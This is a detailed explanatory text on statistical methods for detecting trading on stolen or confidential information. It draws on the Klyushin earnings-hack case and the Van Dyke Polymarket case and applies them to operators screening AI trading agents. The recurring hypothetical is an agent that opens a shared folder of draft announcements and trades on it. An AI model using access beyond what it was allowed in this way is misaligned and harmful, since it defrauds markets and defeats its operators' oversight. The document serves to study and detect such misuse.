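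A delay test can contradict an agent's stated thesis. If the agent says it reacts to fresh news, most of its edge should disappear when the examiner delays its trades by a day. If the edge survives, the profit probably comes from something else.

The test is less helpful for telling a good forecast from a tip. Suppose an agent buys at $100 three days before an earnings report, the price is $101 just before the report, and it jumps to $108 afterwards. Buying just before the report would have captured $7 of the $8 gain, and buying after the jump would have captured none of it. The result would be the same whether the agent had predicted the earnings or read them in a stolen draft.

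### The Klyushin case

Timing and trading patterns were important evidence in a US case about stolen drafts. In February 2023, a Boston jury convicted Vladislav Klyushin, who owned the Moscow IT company M-13, of hacking, wire fraud, securities fraud and conspiracy. A judge later sentenced him to nine years in prison.

The hackers targeted two filing firms, Toppan Merrill and Donnelley Financial Solutions, which help public companies submit reports to the SEC. Companies uploaded draft earnings announcements to the firms' systems hours or days before publishing them. The hackers used stolen employee passwords to download the drafts, and the group bought the companies' shares or sold them short before the results came out.

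The SEC's *Complaint* (2021) describes how quickly this could happen. On May 3, 2018, someone using an internet address linked to Ivan Ermakov, an M-13 employee and former Russian military intelligence officer, opened a company's unpublished earnings report at 1:35 p.m. At 2:48 p.m., another member of the group, Mikhail Irzak, bet on the company's shares. The company announced its earnings at 4:02 p.m., and Irzak took his profit at 9:31 the next morning.

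The group turned about $9 million into close to $100 million by trading around earnings, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Russian Businessman Sentenced to Nine Years in Prison in $93 Million*. It lost close to $10 million on its other trades. The broader stock market rose just over 25% in the same period. The gap between the group's earnings trades and its other trades is a more extreme version of the gap in the invented agent's results, though an earnings specialist who gambled badly elsewhere could also show one.

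Klyushin also had a stated thesis. When Saxo Bank, one of his brokers, asked about his well-timed trades, he credited an M-13 app called Preston, which he said collected public data and recommended shares. The bank in effect compared this explanation with his profits and found that they did not fit. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States* (2024), filed in response to his appeal, the bank's staff could not see how a system supposedly designed for long-term performance produced such large short-term gains. When they tried a demonstration version, it seemed to do little more than display news and social media posts.

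The group often lost money even with the stolen reports. *Sentencing Memorandum of the United States* (2023) puts the group's win rate at 68%. In September 2019, the group put $17.3 million into a position in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, around its earnings report and lost $3.4 million. The invented agent's 70% win rate is close to the group's, although the two rates may be based on different definitions of a win.

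Klyushin denied taking part in the scheme. His lawyer, Maksim Nemtsev, told the jury that the government's case was full of "gaping holes" and "inferences", as Durkin Richer (2023) reported in *Russian millionaire with ties to hacking Hillary Clinton campaign faces U.S. trial*. Nemtsev said that Klyushin was rich long before he traded shares, and that he kept trading shares in many of the same companies after the filing firms discovered the hacks and cut off access.

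### What "less than one in a trillion" rejects

Maxwell Clarke, an economist at the SEC, testified about three patterns in Klyushin's trades. He tested each pattern against the null hypothesis that the two things it linked were unrelated.

| Pattern | Null hypothesis | Chance if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| 343 of 356 earnings trades (96%) were in clients of the two filing firms, which handled 44% of all earnings filings | His choice of earnings events was unrelated to which firm filed the report | Less than 1 in a trillion |
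| He was on the right side of about 85% of the larger earnings surprises | The direction of his trades was unrelated to the direction of the surprise | Less than 1 in a trillion |
| Where there was a known download from Donnelley, his trades always came after it | The timing of his trades was unrelated to the timing of the downloads | Less than 9 in a million |

For the whole group, prosecutors counted more than 2,000 earnings events, over 97% of which went through the two filing firms. They gave the same probability for that pattern, "less than one in a trillion". The events were not all independent, because members of the group often traded on the same announcement. The SEC's complaint mentions "more than 500" announcements by the firms' clients, so prosecutors probably counted some announcements several times.

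The figure for the filing firms rejects only the hypothesis that the choice of trades was unrelated to the choice of filing firm. It does not measure the chance that Klyushin was innocent, or even the chance that the two choices were unrelated. It also does not depend on profit, and would have been the same if he had lost money on every trade.

The government sometimes overstated what the statistic showed. The SEC wrote that it made a lack of connection to the hacks "nearly impossible", but the calculation used no information about the hacks. The U.S. Attorney's Office wrongly wrote in one passage of its brief that p-values measure the likelihood that the null hypothesis is false, though its footnote to the same discussion was correct. Clarke was more careful, testifying that he did not know why the traders had made their decisions. The judge also warned the jury that Clarke was not comparing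 the government's explanation with the defence's.

Klyushin's lawyers objected that Clarke's tests assumed random trading, while people choose shares for reasons. Prosecutors replied that the tests assumed only that those reasons were unrelated to the filing firm. This is correct, but the reasons could have been related to the filing firm indirectly. If Klyushin had preferred software companies, for instance, and most software companies used these two firms, he would often have traded the firms' clients without knowing the firms existed.

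Such a preference would have to be implausibly strong to explain the 96% share. Suppose he had traded only a type of company for which the two firms handled 80% of filings, rather than 44%, and that only 170 of his 356 trades were independent, one for each company he traded. The chance of a 96% share would still be less than one in 100 million. The companies also varied widely in size and industry, which makes a shared characteristic less likely.

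The other two patterns could more easily have innocent explanations. A good forecaster would also be on the right side of most earnings surprises, and so would someone who always predicted a beat in the Polymarket sample described earlier. The timing could also be coincidental, because downloads and earnings trades both tend to happen in the last days before a report. A trader who always bought on the final afternoon would usually buy after the download without knowing about it. A stricter test would look only at trades within those last few days and check whether they became more frequent in the hours after a download.

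### Matching trades to a source of information

The link to the filing firms is stronger evidence than the size of the profits because it is hard to explain by skill. A brilliant analyst could make $90 million, and so could a thief. But the firm that formats a company's earnings report has no influence on the company's sales, so an analyst would have no reason to consider it when choosing what to trade. A thief who can read only two firms' files would trade in the companies that use those firms.

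The group's trading changed when the firms shut out the hackers, which is even harder to explain innocently. After Toppan Merrill did so in January 2020, the group largely stopped trading on its clients' earnings and concentrated on those of Donnelley's clients. After Donnelley blocked the hackers in August, the group almost stopped trading on earnings altogether, and mostly lost money on the earnings trades it still made, according to the U.S. government. A preference for certain companies would not normally change when an outside contractor fixed its security. The change does not directly contradict Nemtsev's claim, since Klyushin could have kept trading the same companies at times when they were not reporting earnings.

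The investigators also had evidence that did not depend on trading patterns. In May 2018, Ermakov updated his iTunes account from an internet address that someone used four minutes later to steal a company's unpublished results. The account of another alleged member, Igor Sladkov, contained photographs of a laptop displaying unpublished earnings. Klyushin sometimes bet on a share moving one way before the hack, then bet the other way after it. Even a single switch like this is useful evidence, because the examiner can ask what new public information could have changed the trader's mind.

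An operator could run a similar test on the invented agent by checking what its software could access. Suppose the agent could open a shared folder containing draft announcements for 20% of the companies it trades. If it never used the folder, about 28 of its 140 earnings trades should involve those companies. If 50 did, the odds against that happening by chance would be more than 50,000 to 1. The operator could then compare the agent's win rate on those 50 trades with its win rate on the other 90. If it won 45 of the 50 and 53 of the 90, the rates would be 90% and 59%. Ordinary skill at predicting earnings would not explain that difference, because both groups are earnings trades.

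The examiner should name the suspected source before running the test. Companies use many auditors, law firms, banks and publicity agencies, and a search through all of them will turn up some coincidences. Klyushin's expert reported a meaningless correlation with a p-value below 1 in 10,000. The link to the filing firms was so strong that, even after a search through a thousand possible sources, the odds of finding it by chance would be less than one in a billion. After the same search, a link with a p-value of 1 in 1,000 could easily be a coincidence.

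## How many trades a flag needs

An examiner planning a test has to know how many trades it will need, because a test on a short record can miss a large edge. That number depends on the ceiling, the smallest edge worth detecting, the test's power, and its false-alarm rate, which is how often it flags an agent whose true edge is exactly at the ceiling.

### Sample sizes for win rates

Call the ceiling p₀ and the win rate the examiner wants to detect p₁. Over n independent trades, the observed win rate of an agent with a true rate of p has a standard deviation of √[p(1 − p)/n]. The examiner flags any agent whose observed rate is above some cutoff, which has to satisfy two equations:

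- **For the false-alarm rate:** cutoff = p₀ + z_α × √[p₀(1 − p₀)/n]
- **For the power:** cutoff = p₁ − z_β × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n]

Here z_α is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed result exceeds with probability α. It is 2.326 for a false-alarm rate of 1%. The corresponding figure for 90% power, z_β, is 1.282. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives

n = {[z_α × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β × √(p₁(1 − p₁))] ÷ (p₁ − p₀)}²

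For a true win rate of 70% against a ceiling of 55%, this is

n = [(2.326 × 0.4975 + 1.282 × 0.4583) ÷ 0.15]² ≈ 135.3

so the examiner needs 136 trades. The table gives results for 90% power.

| True win rate | Ceiling | Trades needed, 1% false alarms | Smallest exact design, 1% false alarms | Trades needed, one-in-a-million false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 55% | 20 | 22 trades, flag at 18 wins | 62 |
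| 80% | 55% | 45 | 45 trades, flag at 33 wins | 133 |
| 70% | 50% | 77 | 80 trades, flag at 51 wins | 220 |
| 70% | 55% | 136 | 138 trades, flag at 90 wins | 388 |
| 65% | 55% | 313 | – | 886 |
| 60% | 55% | 1,275 | – | 3,583 |

The number of trades needed depends most on the gap between the true win rate and the ceiling, because the formula squares that gap. Cutting the gap from 15 points to 5 raises the number of trades about ninefold. If the true win rate is 70%, raising the ceiling from 50% to 55% adds 59 trades.

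Lowering the false-alarm rate from one in 100 to one in a million makes false alarms 10,000 times rarer, but takes fewer than three times as many trades when the true rate is 70% and the ceiling is 55%. An operator screening thousands of agents may want a rate close to one in a million.

The formula treats the number of wins as continuous, which is a poor approximation for small samples. Adding up binomial probabilities gives the exact designs. With 80 trades and a threshold of 51 wins, an agent with no edge sets off a false alarm 0.9% of the time, and the test flags an agent that wins 70% of its trades just under 91% of the time. Adding an 81st trade lowers that detection rate to 89.5%, because the threshold has to rise to 52 wins to keep false alarms below 1%.

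The invented agent made 140 trades before earnings announcements, which is almost exactly enough for a flag. With that many trades, a test against the 55% ceiling at the 1% significance level requires at least 92 wins, and it would flag an agent with a true win rate of 70% about 88% of the time. The invented agent won 98 trades, so the test flags it.

All these figures assume independent trades. If trades come in batches of m, and results within a batch have a correlation of r, the examiner has to multiply the required number of trades by 1 + (m − 1)r. For the batches of ten and correlation of 0.05 assumed earlier, the factor is 1.45, which raises the requirement from 136 trades to about 197. The power of the test on the invented agent's 140 trades falls to about three quarters.

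All these tests have less power when trades are small or infrequent, so an examiner who finds nothing in a short record has learned very little.

### Sample sizes for average returns

For average returns, the calculation is simpler, because the examiner can usually assume that the scatter is the same whether or not the agent has an edge. If σ is the standard deviation of the returns and δ is the gap between the true average and the ceiling, then

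n = [(z_α + z_β) × σ ÷ δ]²

An examiner needs 209 trades for 90% power at a 1% false-alarm rate if the standard deviation is 8% and the gap is 2 percentage points. The examiner needs 834 trades if the gap is 1 point and 53 if it is 4 points. Estimating the standard deviation from the same trades and using a t-test adds about three trades to each figure.

The invented agent's 140 announcement trades are therefore too few for this test. The agent did pass the threshold, with a t of 3.0, but a test at the 1% level would flag only about 74% of agents with a true average of 2.5% against the ceiling of 0.5%.

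The win-rate test needs fewer trades than the test of returns for the invented agent, but it usually needs more, because counting wins ignores how large each gain was. If returns follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8%, an agent that averages 2.5% per trade wins about 62% of its trades, and one that averages 0.5% wins about 52.5%. Telling those two win rates apart would take about 333 trades, compared with 209 for the returns themselves. The invented agent's 70% win rate is well above 62%, which could be luck or the result of selling winners early. An examiner should therefore not choose the win-rate test just because it needs fewer trades.

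Negatively skewed returns need more trades than the formula suggests. An agent that makes many small gains and a few large losses, like an option seller or the seller of crash insurance described earlier, has returns of this kind. If the skewness is −2, a test of 140 trades designed for a 1% false-alarm rate will have a real rate of about 1.9%. With 560 trades, the rate would still be about 1.4%. Positive skewness makes false alarms rarer, and someone who trades on tips might well have positively skewed returns, with a few very large gains.

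### Sharpe ratios and the length of a track record

Sometimes the examiner has a fund's daily or monthly returns but no list of trades. The Sharpe ratio is then the natural measure, as it was for Madoff's fund, but estimating it precisely takes a long record of returns. If daily returns are independent and close to normal, a Sharpe ratio measured over Y years has a standard error of about 1/√Y. After one year the standard error is 1, so a fund with no skill has about a one in six chance of reporting a Sharpe ratio above 1.

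For a given gap between the true Sharpe ratio and the ceiling,

years needed = [(z_α + z_β) ÷ gap]²

At a 1% false-alarm rate and 90% power, detecting a gap of 2 takes about 3.3 years, and detecting a gap of 1 takes about 13. A gap of 0.5, which would be valuable to any investor, takes 52 years. Recording returns every hour instead of every day doesn't shorten these times, because it only splits the same gains and losses into smaller pieces. Making more independent trades does shorten them, because it raises the Sharpe ratio.

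Madoff's reported ratio was about 1.8 higher than the ratio for the simulated version of his strategy. Even with the coarser monthly data, about four and a half years of returns would have been enough to detect a gap that wide, and Markopolos had more than seven.

**Minimum track record length.** Investors more often start with an observed Sharpe ratio and ask how long the record must be before they can believe it. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, derived the answer from the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, which measures how confident an investor can be that the true ratio is above a threshold. The minimum track record length is the number of periods needed for the observed ratio to be significantly higher than that threshold.

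Confirming that one strategy outperforms another can take decades of returns. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) compared a new investment method with two standard portfolios, and the new method's Sharpe ratio looked better. By the paper's calculation, though, establishing the difference at 95% confidence would take 117 years of monthly returns against one portfolio and 52 years against the other.

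López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd (2026), in *Sharpe Ratio Inference*, extended the calculation to returns that are both non-normal and correlated over time. The probabilistic ratio already allowed for skewness and fat tails, but real funds often have smooth returns as well, where a good month tends to follow a good month. The new formula, as the Python package jsharpe (2026) implements it, is

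minimum length = V × [z_α ÷ (SR − SR₀)]²

V = a − b × γ₃ × SR₀ + c × (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR₀²

SR is the observed ratio per period and SR₀ is the threshold. Skewness is γ₃, and γ₄ is kurtosis, which measures how fat the tails are and equals 3 for a normal distribution. The other three terms depend on ρ, the correlation between one period's return and the next:

- a = 1 + 2ρ/(1 − ρ)
- b = 1 + ρ/(1 − ρ) + ρ²/(1 − ρ²)
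- c = 1 + 2ρ²/(1 − ρ²)

skills.sh's *Sharpe Ratio Non-IID Corrections* lists an example from the same research that shows how much this matters. A hedge fund has 24 months of returns with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.456, a skewness of −2.448, a kurtosis of 10.164 and a correlation of 0.2 between successive months. The test uses a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Threshold (monthly Sharpe ratio) | Minimum length if returns were independent and normal | Minimum length with the corrections |
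|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0 months | 19.5 months |
| 0.1 | 21.5 months | 39.4 months |

With a threshold of zero, the skewness and kurtosis terms vanish, and the whole increase comes from the correlation between months. With a threshold of 0.1, the fund's occasional large losses also lengthen the required record, which nearly doubles. An examiner testing a stated thesis will usually need a threshold above zero, because the thesis claims some skill and so sets the ceiling above zero. The fund's 24 months are enough to reject the idea that it has no skill, but far too few to reject the idea that it has only a fairly modest amount.

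The minimum length is also too short to use as the sample size when planning a test, because it is the point at which the observed ratio would just reach the cutoff. A fund whose true ratio equals the observed ratio has only about an even chance of passing at that length, since its measured ratio will fall below the true one about half the time. To get 90% power at a 1% false-alarm rate, an examiner needs a record about 2.4 times as long if returns are nearly normal. In the hedge fund example, a 24-month test against a threshold of zero would detect a true monthly ratio of 0.5 only 59% of the time, compared with 78% if returns were independent and normal.

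*How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, criticises five common errors, including low power and short samples.

Even the corrected formula assumes stable volatility, whereas turbulent days in real markets tend to come together. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a separate formula for this case, using a standard model in which a large price move makes further large moves more likely. It also shows that the error around a Sharpe ratio has its usual bell shape only if averages of squared returns converge at the normal rate as data accumulate, which very heavy tails can prevent. If an agent makes or loses most of its money on a few days, an examiner would do better to work with the individual trades.

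### Checking the results more than once

A sample size calculated in advance is valid for one test at the end. But an operator will check an agent's results every week or month, and will be tempted to flag the agent the first time the p-value falls below the threshold.

Each additional look raises the overall chance of a false alarm. Suppose an agent's true edge is exactly at the ceiling, and each look has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm. If the operator looks ten times at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 10%. With 100 looks, it is about 19%. The overall chance is less than the sum of the individual chances because the looks share most of their data, but it never stops growing. An operator who keeps looking will eventually flag every honest agent whose true edge is at the ceiling.

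One solution is to fix the number of looks in advance and divide the false-alarm rate equally among them. For ten looks and an overall rate of 1%, each test uses a threshold of 0.1%. With a true win rate of 70% and a ceiling of 55%, this raises the number of trades needed for 90% power at the final look from 136 to about 201. The method is simple but slightly too strict, because it ignores the overlap between the looks. Its main drawback is that the operator can't add an eleventh look when something odd happens.

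### A bettor's wealth as evidence

Another solution allows unlimited looks. It uses a hypothetical bettor who starts with $1 and suspects that the agent wins more often than its thesis allows. Before each of the agent's trades, a bookmaker offers a contract at 55 cents that pays $1 if the trade wins. The thesis allows a win rate of at most 55%, so the price is fair if the agent's true win rate is at that ceiling.

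The bettor stakes a third of her money each time. If the trade wins, she has the two thirds she kept plus the payout, which multiplies her money by 2/3 + (1/3) ÷ 0.55, or about 1.273. If it loses, she has two thirds left. At a true win rate of 55%, her average result is

0.55 × 1.273 + 0.45 × 0.667 = 1.00

She can't expect to gain or lose. The same is true of any stake. If she puts a fraction f of her money into a contract with price p, then

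p × (1 − f + f/p) + (1 − p) × (1 − f) = 1

If the agent's true win rate is below the ceiling, her average result is below 1. Her average wealth will still be at most $1 even if she changes her stake between trades based on earlier results, as long as she places each bet before the trade's outcome is known. Her wealth can never be negative, because she can't lose more than she stakes.

These two properties define an e-value, a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 under the null hypothesis. The bettor's wealth divided by her starting amount is therefore an e-value. If she turns $1 into $100 at supposedly fair prices, either she was very lucky or the prices were wrong.

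The French mathematician Jean Ville proved how lucky she would have to be. Ville's inequality states that, under the null hypothesis,

P(wealth ever reaches c times its starting value) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose the bettor stops as soon as she has $100. Stopping early can't raise her average wealth above $1. If she had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching $100, those cases alone would bring her average above $1. Her chance is therefore at most 1%, and this limit holds no matter when or how often the examiner looks.

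The examiner chooses a false-alarm rate α and a way of betting before the first trade, then updates the bettor's wealth after each result and flags the agent the first time that wealth reaches 1/α. If the bettor starts with $1, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is $100. The examiner may stop, continue or look again at any time, but may not give the bettor a new dollar after a losing run, because every restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

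A stake of one third at 55 cents is the best choice if the agent really wins 70% of the time, because it makes the bettor's money grow fastest in the long run. Over the invented agent's 98 wins and 42 losses, it would turn $1 into about $740:

(0.70 ÷ 0.55)⁹⁸ × (0.30 ÷ 0.45)⁴² ≈ 740

The agent would have crossed the $100 threshold by then. For the same record, the binomial test gave odds of 1 in 5,000, while Ville's inequality gives at most 1 in 740. The second figure is less extreme because Ville's inequality allows the record to be checked at any time.

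The result also depends on how well the examiner guesses the edge. A bettor who expected a 65% win rate would have about $340 after the same 140 trades. One who expected 80% would have only about $14, because her larger stakes would lose too much on the losing trades. Choosing stakes to suit a 70% win rate after seeing that win rate would be cheating. If the examiner is unsure of the edge, the bettor can split her dollar at the start among stakes suited to several win rates and add up the results.

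When the true rate is 70%, the bettor reaches $100 after about 100 trades on average, sooner than the 138 a fixed test needs. The number varies with luck, though, and about one in five agents would still be below $100 after 138 trades, while the fixed test would miss one in ten. An operator that can stop an agent as soon as it crosses the threshold will often prefer the bettor, but an examiner with a closed ledger and one question to answer will get more power from the fixed test.

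The 55% price has to be fair given everything that has already happened, so the bettor can't treat ten simultaneous trades in the same industry as ten separate bets. The safe method is to split her money equally among the ten, add up the results when the batch is over, and only then bet on the next batch. She doesn't have to estimate how correlated the trades are, but her wealth usually grows more slowly.

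Returns are also harder to bet on than wins, because the bettor must stay out of debt even after the worst trade. If the agent only buys shares, she can multiply her money by 1 plus each trade's abnormal return minus the 0.5% ceiling. If the invented agent's 140 returns are roughly symmetrical, that would turn $1 into only about $10. Larger stakes would do better on these trades but could leave her in debt if one share collapsed, so her wealth would no longer be an e-value. The examiner may cap the gains that count, which only makes the test stricter, but must not cap the losses.

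### The bets on Maduro's removal

On a prediction market, the trader under investigation can be the bettor. If contract prices are fair, the growth of the trader's own money is an e-value. The case of Gannon Ken Van Dyke shows how much a single large win adds to the evidence.

Van Dyke is a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces. Prosecutors say that from about December 8, 2025, he helped plan and carry out the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, then president of Venezuela, and that he had signed an agreement not to reveal classified information. He opened a Polymarket account on about December 26. The CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) lists his purchases of "yes" shares in a contract on whether Maduro would be out of power by January 31. (The CFTC, or Commodity Futures Trading Commission, is the US derivatives regulator.)

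| Time of purchase (US Eastern) | Shares |
|---|---|
| Evening of December 30 | about 14,600 |
| Evening of January 1 | 73,700 |
| Morning of January 2 | about 90,300 |
| 8:30 to 10 p.m. on January 2 | more than 250,000 |

US forces seized Maduro in the early hours of January 3. President Trump announced it at about 4:21 a.m., and within four minutes the price rose from 37.5 cents to 95.5 cents. Van Dyke had bought 436,000 shares at an average of about 7.4 cents each. They cost him about $32,538 and paid out about $436,000. He also made more than $5,000 on three other contracts about Venezuela.

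The sources differ slightly on the total stake. Skadden's *SDNY, CFTC Announce Parallel Enforcement Actions Against U.S. Army Soldier* (2026) and ABC News' *Jury selection starts in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026) both give $33,934. The ABC News article cites the indictment and lists 13 trades from December 27 to January 2. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* gives $33,034 and dates the last bet to January 26, which must be a mistake because the main contract had paid out on January 3. All three report a profit of over $400,000, and the two that give an exact figure report $409,881.

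A grand jury indictment of Van Dyke dated April 21, 2026, became public two days later, and the CFTC sued him the same day. He faces three counts under the Commodity Exchange Act, one of wire fraud and one of making an unlawful monetary transaction. He has pleaded not guilty. According to Skadden, neither the Justice Department nor the CFTC had previously alleged insider trading on a prediction market.

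Much of the legal argument has been about whether the contracts are "swaps", a type of derivative that the Commodity Exchange Act covers. The defence asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that they are not. Fisher (2026) reported in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* that in October the judge was still considering whether the bet could count as insider trading. The request for dismissal failed, but Tupikova (2026) writes in *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets* that the swap question was left for trial. Jury selection began in Manhattan on December 7, 2026. Van Dyke's lawyers plan to argue that such trading by military personnel was not widely seen as illegal or improper. Prosecutors want the judge to restrict that argument unless Van Dyke can show that he knew of other people's bets when he placed his own.

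Van Dyke's total stake grew roughly thirteenfold, from about $34,000 to about $444,000. By Ville's inequality, a bettor at fair prices has at most a 1 in 13 chance of ever doing this. Direct calculation gives almost the same answer, since a fairly priced contract that costs 7.4 cents should pay out about once in 13.5 times. A 1% test would not flag the account. If the examiner allows for some skill at reading the news by applying the earlier factor of 1.22 to the odds, the chance rises to about 1 in 11, which makes the evidence weaker.

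The amount bet doesn't affect this calculation, so the evidence against someone who bet $10 at the same price would be equally strong. The three smaller contracts add almost no evidence, because the same raid decided whether all of them gained value.

The price of a winning bet limits how much evidence it can provide. For a single win to pass a 1% test, Van Dyke would have had to buy at 1 cent or less. Two wins at 7.4 cents on unrelated events, with the first payout staked on the second, would pass that test by multiplying the money about 180 times. A one-in-a-million test would need six such wins. But the CFTC says he used this wallet for no other trading on Polymarket, so there are no other events to test and no ordinary trades to compare with these. The sign-randomization study reportedly required at least ten events, so it would have excluded this account.

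The timing of the bets is more suspicious than the profit. The contract had about 32 days left when he first bought, and Maduro was removed from power within four days. If his removal had been equally likely on each of the remaining days, the chance of it happening within five days of the first purchase would have been about 1.2%. This is a much stronger result than 1 in 13, but the five-day window was chosen after the event. A two-week window would give about 3%.

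The larger problem is that the account attracted attention because it won. About 9,300 of the long-shot bets counted by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective paid off. Those bets could cost up to 35 cents a share, but with so many winning bets, some people with no inside information will win at long odds shortly before a surprising event.

The case against Van Dyke therefore depends on facts about him rather than on probability. Prosecutors say that he had access to the plans before he bet, and that on January 6, after reports of unusual trading had appeared, he asked Polymarket to delete his account and falsely claimed to have lost access to his email. If the jury accepts that he knew about the raid, that would explain why he bought "yes" shares the night before, without any need for a statistical test.

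## Screening many agents at once

A test that rarely flags an honest agent can still flag many of them when an operator runs it on thousands of agents. Wang and Saxena (2026) write in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* that by September 2026 Robinhood, a US retail broker, had reported more than 150,000 accounts on which AI agents trade. If all of those agents were honest, with true edges exactly at the ceiling, a test with a 1% false-alarm rate would still flag about 1,500 accounts.

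### How many flags are false

Suppose an operator screens 10,000 agents, 1% of which misuse information. The test has a 1% false-alarm rate and 90% power.

| | Agents | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse information | 100 | 90 |
| Honest | 9,900 | 99 |
| Total | 10,000 | 189 |

Of the 189 flags, 99 (about 52%) are false. The test wrongly flags only 1% of honest agents, but honest agents outnumber dishonest ones 99 to 1.

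Bayes' theorem gives the general result. If π is the share of agents that misuse information and α is the false-alarm rate, then

P(honest, given a flag) = (1 − π) × α ÷ [(1 − π) × α + π × power]

If only one agent in 1,000 misuses information, the same 10,000 agents would produce 9 correct flags and about 100 false ones, so about 92% of the flags would be false. Nobody knows π, the share of trading agents that misuse information, so an operator should repeat the calculation with several values. López de Prado and colleagues list the underlying mistake, confusing a p-value with the probability that the skill is real, among their five common errors.

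A stricter threshold removes most of the false flags but misses more of the real cases. With 140 trades and a ceiling of 55%, lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to one in 10,000 raises the threshold from 92 wins to 100. The test would then flag fewer than one honest agent on average, but it would catch only about 39% of agents with a true win rate of 70%, down from 88%. Only longer records can reduce both false flags and missed cases.

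The table also holds only if no honest agent beats the ceiling. Suppose 200 of the honest agents are so good at reading public filings that they win as often as the dishonest ones. The test would flag 180 of them, along with 90 dishonest agents and 97 others, so only about a quarter of the flags would point to misuse. A correction for the number of tests can't remove those 180 flags, because these agents have real edges above the ceiling.

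### The Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections

The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of agents tested. An agent at the 55% ceiling would equal or beat the invented agent's 98 wins out of 140 about 2 times in 10,000. If the operator found the agent by screening 1,000, the corrected p-value is 0.2, and the agent would have needed 100 wins to be flagged at the 5% level.

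The flag fails only because the examiner allowed 5 points of skill. With a ceiling of 50%, the original probability would be 1.2 in a million and the corrected one about 0.001, so the flag would survive. The test of average returns would fail the correction even with a ceiling of zero. Its probability is 1 in 550, which means that about two in every 1,000 agents at the ceiling would do as well.

The figure of 0.2 applies to the worst case, in which all 1,000 agents have true win rates of exactly 55%. If only 50 of them were that good and the rest had no edge, the chance that any would reach 98 wins would be about 1%. An operator with reliable evidence about how skill varies among its agents could use a less strict correction.

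The correction also depends on why the examiner chose to test the agent. If a colleague had reported the agent for opening a confidential folder, and the examiner had then tested only that agent, the examiner would count one test. The examiner needs a dated record of the report, since it is easy to find a reason for suspicion after seeing the profits.

Bonferroni limits the chance of falsely flagging even one agent. Harvey and Liu (2013), in *Backtesting*, consider this appropriate for a space mission, where one failed part can be catastrophic, but too strict for most financial decisions. They prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged agents for which the null hypothesis is true.

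The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this in three steps:

1. Sort the N p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at rank k with (k ÷ N) × q, where q is the false discovery rate the operator will accept.
3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit, and flag that agent and every agent ranked before it.

The table applies both corrections at 5% to six p-values from Harvey and Liu's paper.

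| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| 3 | 0.0128 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 |
| 4 | 0.0135 | 0.0083 | 0.0333 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0417 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 |

Bonferroni keeps only the first result, while Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first four. The basic Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works if the tests are independent or positively related. Harvey and Liu use a stricter version that works for any relationship between the tests and keeps the same four results. It divides each limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N, which is 2.45 for six tests and about 7.5 for 1,000.

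Under the basic procedure, the invented agent's flag would stand if at least three of the other 999 agents had p-values as small as its own. The other agents' results matter, even though they don't change this agent's record, because luck would produce at most 0.2 p-values this small on average among 1,000 honest agents. If there are four, most of them probably have another cause.

### A benchmark for the best record

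An operator may skip the full screen and simply look at its most profitable agent. That agent needs a higher benchmark than an agent chosen at random, because the best of many records will look impressive even if nobody has any skill. If N agents have independent records and no skill, the best measured Sharpe ratio among them will average about

s × [(1 − γ) × z(1/N) + γ × z(1/(N × e))]

Here s is the standard error of one Sharpe ratio, and z(x) is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed result exceeds with probability x. The constants γ and e are about 0.577 and 2.718. After one year, s is about 1, which gives these values:

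| Agents without skill | Average Sharpe ratio of the best after one year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.3 |

*The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) tests the observed ratio against this benchmark instead of zero and corrects for non-normal returns. Dehkordi and colleagues applied the method to their news-trading strategies. They had run 545 trials by the time they evaluated the strategies on 139 days of data, so the benchmark was 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 a year, and none of the strategies came close to it.

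The same reasoning applies to win rates. Among 1,000 agents with true win rates of 55%, the best would typically win about 96 of its 140 trades, only two fewer than the invented agent's 98.

The count of trials should include versions that never traded. If a developer tested 50 versions of an agent on the same data and launched the best, its record on those data should be judged as the best of 50. Harvey and Liu point out that outsiders rarely see the whole history of tests, so they often have to estimate the number of trials. Trades made after the launch avoid this selection bias because they weren't used to choose the version.

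### When the agents are copies of one model

Operators often run many agents on the same language model. A thousand copies that read the same filings will tend to buy the same shares, so one lucky earnings season can make hundreds of them look skilled. Their records therefore contain much less information than those of a thousand independent agents.

The earlier adjustment for batches of related trades, which *Hidden Clones* (2026) credits to Kish's work from 1965, also gives the effective number of independent agents:

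effective number = N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

where ρ is the average correlation between two agents' results. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts by one model at a mathematics problem. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, they are worth only 2.6 independent attempts. A thousand copies with the same correlation would be worth 3.3.

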